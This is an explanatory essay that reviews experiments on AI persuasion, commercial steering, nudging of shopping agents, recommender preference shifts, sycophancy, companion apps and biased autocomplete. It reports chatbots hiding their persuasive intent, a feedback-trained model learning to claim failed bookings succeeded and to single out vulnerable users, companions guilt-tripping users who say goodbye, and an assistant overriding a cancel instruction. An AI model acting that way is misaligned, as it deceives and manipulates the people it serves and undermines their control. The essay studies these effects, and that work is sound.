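Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the clearest test of commercial steering in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, and told them they would receive it afterwards. Software marked a random fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. People who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

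About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine with sponsored books at the top of each page. The other four had a chatbot that recommended five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. Of these, one came with "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning, and another had instructions to hide what it was doing.

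| Version of the shop | Sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers | Detection score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 224 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 268 | 3.6 |
| Persuasive chatbot | 612 | 17.9 |
| Persuasive chatbot, with labels and a warning | 555 | 35.1 |
| Persuasive chatbot that hides its intent | 407 | 9.5 |

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot by itself added only 44 sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers, which could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade shoppers added another 344, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they followed that instruction.

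Labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 57 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. Labels could still be useful, because a rough 95% interval calculated from the published standard errors runs from 125 fewer sponsored choices per 1,000 to 11 more. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled chatbot about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so random assignment did not rule out differences between the two groups of participants. Even if the labels prevented 125 sponsored choices per 1,000, the persuasive chatbot would still have sold more than twice as many sponsored books as the search engine.

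After people had chosen, the researchers asked whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. Only 22% of people who used the unlabelled persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but they were usually right about which books were promoted, as about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

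The score of 35 for the labelled version is harder to interpret. A low score does not necessarily mean that people missed the labels, because someone who has seen a clear "Sponsored" label may not consider the shop biased.

When the chatbot's persuasion was hidden, it produced 205 fewer sponsored choices per 1,000 than open persuasion, but still about 140 more than neutral descriptions. Only 15% of shoppers noticed any bias, so a company worried about its reputation might accept the smaller effect.

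### How the chatbots sold the books

Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in the models' descriptions of sponsored books than in their descriptions of other books. Claims that a book suited the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, and descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely told outright lies, and demonstrably false praise was only about 3 points more common for sponsored books. They also made unsponsored books less attractive by adding caveats or warnings to them far more often and giving many of them only a flat, brief description.

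This treatment of the alternatives predicted success better than the praise did. With other tactics held constant, a shopper was about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one than if it treated both alike. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the shopper's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. A shopper's early interest in a sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to say more about it and less about the rest.

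These tactics also make the steering hard to catch by checking facts. A reader could check every sentence about five books and find almost nothing false, even if the descriptions gave a good reason to read the sponsored book and none to read the other four. If Anna's assistant described one pension fund warmly and in detail and gave each of the others a dull line, she would see every fund but would not get a fair comparison.

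### Did readers stand by their choices?

If people are autonomous when they act on desires they would endorse on reflection, we need to know what these shoppers thought once they learned about the steering. To test this, Salvi and colleagues first let them swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no statistically significant differences between the versions of the shop. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search engine.

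Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created genuine conviction, since steered shoppers valued their books as much as other shoppers did and mostly kept them after learning the truth. That interpretation seems too strong, because the books cost $7.40 on average and about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to their book. Few can have cared much about their choice, whichever version of the shop they used.

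The fall of 5 points is also a larger share of the shoppers who kept their book at first. If 350 of 1,000 did so, a net fall of 50 is one in seven of them. Many of those 350 had picked an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider. If people initially kept sponsored and unsponsored books at the same rate, and the whole fall came from those with sponsored ones, nearly a quarter of that group changed their minds.

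More importantly, nobody could switch to a different book. A reader may prefer the book she has to a dollar and still wish she had heard a fair account of the others. To find out whether people endorsed their choices, researchers would have to let them choose again from the catalogue, with neutral descriptions, and count how many switched.

People who chose the sponsored books probably ended up little worse off, because those books were as good as the rest. A real company would have more reason to promote whatever earned it the most money, which could be worse for the customer. On the other hand, the researchers had asked people not to look up the books elsewhere, and the choice mattered little. Someone choosing a laptop or a pension fund would have more reason to get a second opinion.

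### Advertising in real chatbots

Companies have started to put advertising around AI answers. Google began showing ads in its AI Overviews in 2024. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see on its apps. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". Anthropic said around the same time that it would keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

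When OpenAI announced its test, it promised to label ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. An ad that follows these rules is more like the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which hardly increased sponsored choices, than the persuasive ones. The promise to keep answers independent is therefore the important one. The experiment suggests that labels would give users limited protection if a company broke that promise.

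Users cannot easily check that promise. In the book experiment, the neutral and persuasive chatbots had the same interface and differed only in their hidden instructions. A model could also acquire a commercial slant during training, without any such instruction. Salvi and colleagues suggest a strict separation between recommending products and promoting them, and independent audits of system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives its model.

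### Steering people towards worse options

The sponsored books were random, so steering did not push people towards bad ones. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, each with one good option and three designed to harm the person who chose them. The problems were either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. The harmful trackers included one that cost more than the buyer's budget and one that looked cheap but needed a subscription.

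People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. A neutral version of the model was instructed to help them. A manipulative version had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one.

In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the manipulative version and 12.8% with the neutral one. The figures for the financial problems are less certain because the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, while its results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%. The difference is either about 27 or about 33 percentage points. Sabour and colleagues also tested a version with a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency, but it steered people no better than the version with only the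 hidden goal.

These differences reflect both the harm from the manipulative model's bad advice and the benefit of the neutral model's good advice. In the financial problems, the neutral model moved people to the good option 31.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative model. A group that decided without AI would have separated the two effects. The participants also had no money or friendships at risk, which may have made them more willing to go along with the model.

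Most people who used the manipulative model did not seem to suspect anything. In the financial problems, 87% considered it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments. When the model was given the list of tactics, 29% did. The tactics made the ulterior motive easier to notice but did not make the model more effective.

### Manipulation with money at stake

Google DeepMind's experiments, run by Akbulut and colleagues, gave people a reason to care about the result and used a much larger sample of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards that favoured one side.

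The researchers gave Gemini a hidden goal under two conditions. In "explicit steering", they also told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. In "non-explicit steering", they gave it no instructions to manipulate people and told it not to deceive them or invent facts.

In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a riskier one, and could then stake a further bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. People in the finance and health studies could also ask to consult an adviser. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants did not know this and believed their bonuses were at stake.

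Akbulut and colleagues looked separately at people who initially disagreed with the AI or the cards and switched sides, and at people who were neutral or already agreed and came to agree more strongly.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger agreement | Both kinds of steering beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and explicit beat non-explicit | Non-explicit did worse than the cards |
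| Changing sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Explicit beat non-explicit and the cards |
| Signing a petition or asking for an adviser | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Giving up or staking money | No clear difference | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |

The AI changed beliefs more often than it changed behaviour, and only two of the six behavioural outcomes clearly increased. One of those two, signing a petition, partly repeats the result for beliefs, because the researchers offered each person a petition that matched their final opinion. People the AI had persuaded could therefore sign on its side just because they now saw that petition.

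On health, the AI was mostly no more effective than cards with slanted reviews, but this doesn't show that people are hard to steer. The cards claimed to contain reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, so they may have steered people quite well. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on other topics, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. The finance results could overstate how well the AI steers people. Talking to the model may have helped people understand the funds better than reading cards did, so some of the shift may reflect learning.

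How often the model used manipulative cues was a poor predictor of how much it influenced people. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet the two were about equally effective. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Disparaging other people or groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These correlations are weak evidence, because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. A model may also appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt seem to backfire.

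Counting cues can still measure process harm, but it can miss steering that works in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight cues, including false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. None of them covers giving rival products dull descriptions, which was one of the best predictors of success in the book experiment.

The results also varied by country, mainly between India and the other two countries. Indian participants were more willing to take action in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them came to agree more strongly. A company that tested its model only on Americans could therefore misjudge the model's effect elsewhere.

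### Changing minds and prompting action

Changing what people believe and getting them to act may be different skills. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied both in two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. An AI tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament or better treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

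After about seven minutes of conversation, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second than a control group that had chatted about an unrelated topic. In the first experiment, they also gave the campaign an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. Part of the effect may come from drawing people's attention to the cause, which the control group's conversation did not mention.

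The researchers then compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions from the first experiment. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across the eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both figures are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

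The results for individual strategies are better evidence of a difference between increasing support and getting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support, as in earlier experiments on political opinions. But it was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments increased them by 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from letting the model choose among all the strategies.

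Facts can still lead to action. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more in donations than professional canvassers. The AI relied on facts about what a donation achieves, which are different from facts about how serious a problem is.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, and increased signatures mainly among people who already did. Getting supporters to sign may strengthen their agency, since many people mean to act on their beliefs and never get round to it. But the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and some strategies pressured people, for example by getting them to imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. Someone who signs for that reason might still be glad she did, but the researchers did not ask people later whether they stood by their signatures.

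As in the book experiment, people gave up little by taking the action. The participants were also paid to talk to the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that holding people's attention may be the harder part outside a survey.

### How strong is an ordinary nudge?

Nudges were steering people long before chatbots, and their record helps put these numbers in perspective. Some nudges have large effects. In a well-known American study cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), automatic enrolment raised new employees' participation in a company pension plan from 49% to 86%. Others have much smaller effects, such as letters comparing households' electricity use with their neighbours', which reduced consumption by about 2%.

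In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 67th percentile. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data the same year and, after correcting for publication bias, estimated an average effect of only 0.04 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.14). That would move the same person to about the 52nd percentile.

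Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in journals than studies that don't. Small studies have imprecise results, so they usually reach statistical significance only if they find a large effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, the average of the published studies will be too high. Mertens and colleagues had found signs of this bias too, but the two groups disagreed about how much of the average it explained. The answer depends on statistical assumptions about unpublished studies.

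DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of this problem in another 2022 paper by using the complete records of two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with about 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. Publication bias seems to explain much of the gap, though the academic trials also tested different kinds of nudges.

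An average near zero suggests that most changes in presentation have small effects, though particular nudges may still have large ones, as automatic enrolment seems to. The book experiment fits this pattern, because putting sponsored books first had little effect whether people used a search engine or a chatbot. The large effect came from a model that could talk about the books and adapt to what each reader told it, which goes well beyond a nudge. As with nudges, the effects of AI steering could still be smaller than in experiments once companies and agencies use the techniques on people who have other things to do.

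### Steering the delegate

People are starting to let AI agents do their shopping, and websites can steer these agents too. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, running on six models, to a simulated online supermarket. Each agent chose between two products in six categories, such as coffee and pasta. Some pages had one product already selected, and others had a note saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product was favoured in this way, so agents that ignored the preselection or the note would choose the favoured product half the time.

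More reasoning made agents less likely to accept a default but slightly more likely to follow other customers. Agents chose the preselected product about 92% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 86% of the time with the models' reasoning turned up. For the product with the satisfaction note, the figures were about 96% and 98%. These are averages, and the models differed widely. With more reasoning, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 48% of the time, down from 84%, which means that the default no longer affected it.

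Halimeh and colleagues conclude that agents are highly susceptible to nudges, and that the ones they tested responded more strongly than the people in the original experiment. But following the nudge may have been reasonable. The user gave no preferences about price, taste or ingredients, and customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose between two similar packets of pasta. Accepting a default also makes sense if neither option is better. A harder test would be to tell the agent what the user wants and then nudge it towards a product that doesn't fit. If the agent still followed the nudge, it would be putting the shop's interests above the user's.

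Sellers have a reason to adapt their pages to these agents. Frey and Ethayarajh looked for signs of this on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They call a change to the presentation of options a "mecha-nudge" if it influences AI agents without making the options materially harder for people to judge. To detect such changes, they measured how much a listing's text helps a model predict whether an AI would select the product. If the model gives the AI's actual decision a probability *p* without the text and *q* with it, the text provides

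log₂(*q*/*p*) bits of information.

For example, a listing that raises the probability from 50% to 80% provides log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The researchers included equal numbers of selected and rejected products, so the average cannot exceed 1 bit.

Listings from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 provided 0.645 bits on average, and later ones provided 0.143 bits more, roughly like raising the probability of a correct prediction from 78% to 86%. In a separate test, later listings were no more informative to people, which counts against the idea that sellers had learned to write better descriptions. AI-written text does not seem to explain the change either. When the researchers had an AI rewrite the older listings without changing the facts, the measure rose by only 0.018 bits.

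The study's results suggest that the text of online shops is changing in ways that affect machines more than the people who read it. They do not show that sellers are successfully steering AI agents, because the measure also rises when a listing makes a product easier to reject. Sellers may also have copied successful competitors without thinking about AI, and many other things changed after 2022.

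Delegation gives others a second place to steer Anna's choice. If she asks an agent to find and open a pension fund, the agent can be influenced by its operator through hidden instructions and by the fund provider through the design of the provider's website. If she had visited the site herself, she might have noticed a preselected fund or an oversized badge, but when the agent does it for her, she sees only the fund it chose.

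## Do AI systems influence people when nobody has told them to?

In the book experiment, chatbots promoted the sponsored titles because researchers had instructed them to. AI systems can also influence people without being told to. Training can reward a system for changing its users or for telling them what they want to hear, and a model can pick up an unintended slant from its training data. Researchers have shown that systems develop these tendencies. It is less certain how much real people change as a result, because the most harmful examples come from simulations, and several of the best experiments on people used a bias that researchers had planted.

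### How training can reward changing the user

Some recommender systems and most leading chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to get a higher score, called a reward. The reward might be a click, a minute of viewing or a thumbs-up.

Let uₜ stand for the user's state at step t, including her preferences and beliefs, and aₜ for what the system shows her. The system earns a reward r(uₜ, aₜ) at each of n steps. Far-sighted training favours whichever way of choosing actions gives the highest expected total,

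J = E[r(u₁, a₁) + r(u₂, a₂) + … + r(uₙ, aₙ)],

where E means the average over everything left to chance. Each state after the first depends on the state before it and on what the system has just shown. If the user never changed, the system could raise its total only by learning what she likes. Because she does change, it can also raise the total by making her easier to please. Nobody has to program that aim, and the formula contains nothing about whether she would welcome the change.

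Suppose a video app chooses twice whether to show someone a cookery video or angry political commentary. In this invented example, cookery gives the system a reward of 0.6 each time and doesn't change her, for a total of 1.2. Commentary gives only 0.5 at first, but it changes her so that the next commentary video gives 0.9, for a total of 1.4. A short-sighted system, which counts only the next reward, picks cookery. A far-sighted one, which counts both, picks commentary. It does so even if it gives the later reward much less weight. If it multiplies that reward by a discount γ, commentary wins whenever 0.5 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.6 + 0.6γ, which means any γ above one third.

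A short-sighted system can still change people by accident. If angry commentary had earned 0.61 at first, the short-sighted system would have shown it too, and the user would have changed just as much. We also can't tell from the arithmetic whether the change is bad. The same figures could describe someone who acquires a taste for jazz and is glad to have it. Her autonomy depends on whether she would endorse the change on reflection, which the reward does not measure.

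### Preference shifts in a simulated feed

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this incentive on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards what they expected the system to show them. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so serving them earned the system more reward.

The far-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. The far-sighted system got more engagement, 7.49 compared with 5.71. But when Carroll and colleagues evaluated the same choices by users' original tastes, the far-sighted system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99.

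Original tastes are a crude standard, since people change anyway and few would want a system that kept them as they were. The researchers therefore added a score based on "natural" shifts, meaning how users' tastes would have changed with randomly chosen items. They then trained a recommender on current, original and natural tastes, weighted equally.

In the video example, commentary scores 1.4 by the user's current tastes and 1.0 by her original ones. The third score uses the tastes she would have developed naturally. If her tastes would not have changed, commentary scores 1.0 again, for a total of 3.4. Cookery scores 1.2 on all three measures, for a total of 3.6, so the system shows her cookery. If she would have come to like commentary anyway, its third score is 1.4 and its total is 3.8, so the system shows her commentary.

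This method worked in the simulation. The far-sighted recommender's score by original tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to change people. A random feed is also a strange model of how tastes develop naturally. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, but not how often real recommenders behave this way. The experiment on X found that a feed changed people's opinions within seven weeks. It did not find that the algorithm had learned to change them because this increased engagement.

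### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can also raise its score by winning approval that it doesn't deserve. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models, which played the users. Nobody told the Meta model to deceive anyone. Each round of training made it more likely to give replies like the well-rated ones and less likely to give replies like the badly rated ones.

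In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which they could not check, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel. In another setting, modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the chatbot had already been through safety training. Google's Gemma 2 models developed similar habits.

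The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the chatbot didn't need to plan ahead. A user who can't see that a booking failed will immediately reward the chatbot for saying it succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Even when these were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and to encourage harmful behaviour only in them. To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48. Encouraging only the vulnerable users changes it by 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01. Training still favours this tiny gain because it doesn't lower other users' ratings.

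Two remedies had limited success. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the trained models.

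Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they admit that some of these were unrealistic. But they point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which real people rated a model's answers. Training on human feedback made that model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in routine tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Nobody reported that the model had learned to target vulnerable people, but the episode shows that training on approval can make a widely used product flatter its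 users.

### What flattery does to judgement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a report from the European think tank CFG, states that models endorse users' judgements around 45% more often than people do. It does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If people endorsed 40% of judgements, models would endorse 58% if the increase is relative and 85% if it is in percentage points.

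People learn little from an assistant's approval if it approves almost everything. Suppose half of Anna's financial plans are good, and her assistant approves 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. A plan it approves has about a 51% chance of being good, barely more than the 50% chance it had before, though Anna may feel that she has had a second opinion.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic replies affect people. They ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. People who received sycophantic replies were more convinced they were right, and less willing to repair the relationship, than people who received replies less ready to take their side. Part of this gap may come from the comparison replies making people more conciliatory.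 The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If a company trains a model on those ratings, it will reinforce the behaviour that made people's judgement more one-sided. This can happen to people who are not especially gullible, because someone in an argument can rarely tell from their own side of the story that the chatbot should have disagreed.

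An assistant can also give too little weight to what its user says. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes assistants that set aside a current instruction because of what they inferred from earlier conversations. One user reported that an assistant refused to write another image prompt because he had already announced several "final" attempts, which it took as a sign of procrastination.

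In Yang's experiment with 360 people, one version of an assistant wrote a letter of suspension when the instruction was to cancel. Of the people who got this letter, 75% sent it. Only 11 of the senders said at the end that they still wanted to cancel, so most had apparently accepted the milder step or come to prefer it. Those 11 are the clearest cases of lost control, because they did something they did not want to do. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent carried out the instruction. Open resistance was more of a nuisance, but it left people better able to notice the disagreement and decide for themselves.

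### Companions that don't want a goodbye

Companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or romantic partner, make more money when people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In roughly four in ten, the chatbot answered the goodbye with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

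In follow-up experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The ratio is large partly because people normally do very little in a chat after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect, so the extra time is poor evidence that people wanted to continue. Some tactics also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good, so a company that tracks only session length could damage its business.

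It's unclear whether anyone designed these replies. A developer might have instructed the model to keep people talking, training might have favoured replies that did so, or the model might be imitating clingy characters in fiction. The farewells look the same in all three cases. At least one wellness app in the research showed no such tactics, so a chatbot can offer emotional support without them.

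Yang's collection of public complaints includes reports that AI companions begged users not to delete them, and that role-play systems wrote the user's character as staying after the user had decided to leave. Yang searched for reports of this kind, so they can't show how common the behaviour is.

### Suggestions that change the writer

Autocomplete can influence people while they are still forming an opinion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without AI suggestions. The others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour either praise or criticism of social media.

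People writing alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. The paper describes people writing with the assistant favourable to social media as 2.04 times more likely to do so. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise to about 44% of sentences rather than 57%.

The assistant also affected what people said they believed. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to what Xu and colleagues found for slanted search summaries.

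Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing. People accepted 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant and wrote 63% without using its suggestions. The slant was stronger among those who finished quickly, but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on a post of about five sentences. The influence also appeared from the first sentence, which makes it less likely that the suggestions' arguments gradually persuaded people.

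One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from what they find themselves writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, gives this idea some support. In two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, biased suggestions had more influence as autocomplete than as static text. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

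But Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text, so writing the suggested words can't be the whole explanation. Those people still saw the suggestions while composing their own sentences, and an argument may be harder to ignore when it appears as they write than when it appears in a separate passage.

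Most participants did not notice the bias. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's called its suggestions unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed with it did. In the later experiments, warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce its effect. This seems to count against the view that manipulation works only while it stays hidden. A defender of that view can reply that the influence was still hidden, because a general warning doesn't tell people which of their thoughts came from the assistant.

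In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences that the assistant suggested took the intended side. The results show how a slanted assistant could influence its users, and an ordinary assistant with a weaker slant would presumably influence them less.

### Slant that nobody planted

An AI model can learn a bias from people and pass it on in a stronger form. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. At first, they had a slight tendency to answer "sad". An AI trained on such answers exaggerated this tendency and answered "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change their minds. They switched about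 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Over time, they also became more likely to answer "sad" before seeing the AI's answer.

Nobody was trying to make people see faces as sadder. The researchers had told participants that the AI was trained for the task, so deferring to it was reasonable. Few people hold strong views about ambiguous faces. Political opinions are harder to shift, but a model's political slant could spread to its users in the same way.

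Many studies have found that chatbots lean left on average. Early ones often gave models a political questionnaire, which is a weak test because few users ask for answers on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed that models' answers changed when the models could reply freely. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead had about 10,000 Americans judge open-ended answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. This is good evidence of how people perceive the answers, but people can also see a slant in an accurate answer.

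The best direct evidence on whether such a slant affects voters comes from Potter and colleagues (2024). They had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three chatbots, none of which had been instructed to persuade. Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study compared the same people before and after the conversation, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that had talked about something else. The change is also smaller than those in many experiments where researchers told chatbots to argue for a side. But ordinary conversations are far more common, and if a popular model leans the same way for everyone, its small effects add up.

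### Counting persuasion in everyday conversations

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where users had only asked for information or advice. The researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, they told each model to persuade in some of its conversations. A language model checked the replies for 40 techniques.

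When AI systems had no instructions to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies still contained at least one of the persuasion techniques counted in the audit. The most common, in 68.9% of replies, was "logical appeal", which means giving reasons. Others were evidence, encouragement and asking the user to reflect. These categories are broad enough to cover a teacher explaining why the sky is blue, and logical appeal was most frequent in the general-knowledge conversations, at 82%. Much of what the audit found is rational persuasion or plain explanation, and neither threatens agency.

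Among popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique. Chatbots tend to write longer replies, which gives them more chances to use one, so the comparison doesn't show that chatbots push people harder. The human comments relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and only the human comments included threats.

The differences between kinds of conversation are more useful than the total. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. It might comfort a distressed person or confirm a harmful belief, and the label doesn't show which. When instructed to persuade, the models used framing more often, while invitations to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points to 3.7% of replies. An adviser who respects someone's autonomy would encourage reflection, so a drop like this may be a better warning sign than the number of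 techniques.

An audit of this kind measures how often a model behaves in a certain way, which Akbulut and colleagues call propensity, but not how the behaviour affects people. A higher propensity does not necessarily mean a greater effect. In their policy experiments, the model did not have more influence when it used more manipulative cues.

A low average propensity can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a model behaves badly with only 2% of users, as in the simulated therapy conversations, an auditor who checks 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the auditor checks 150 users, the chance is still about 5%. The test users also need to be realistic, because the behaviour would not appear in a conversation without the cues that mark someone as vulnerable.

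### Can it be manipulation if nobody meant it?

Some orchids resemble female wasps so closely that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. The orchids don't intend this, but the resemblance exists because of its effect on wasps. Similarly, training kept the booking chatbot's lie because users who believed it gave better ratings. A political slant is different if the model picked it up only because it was in the training text, since the slant's effect on readers played no part in producing it.

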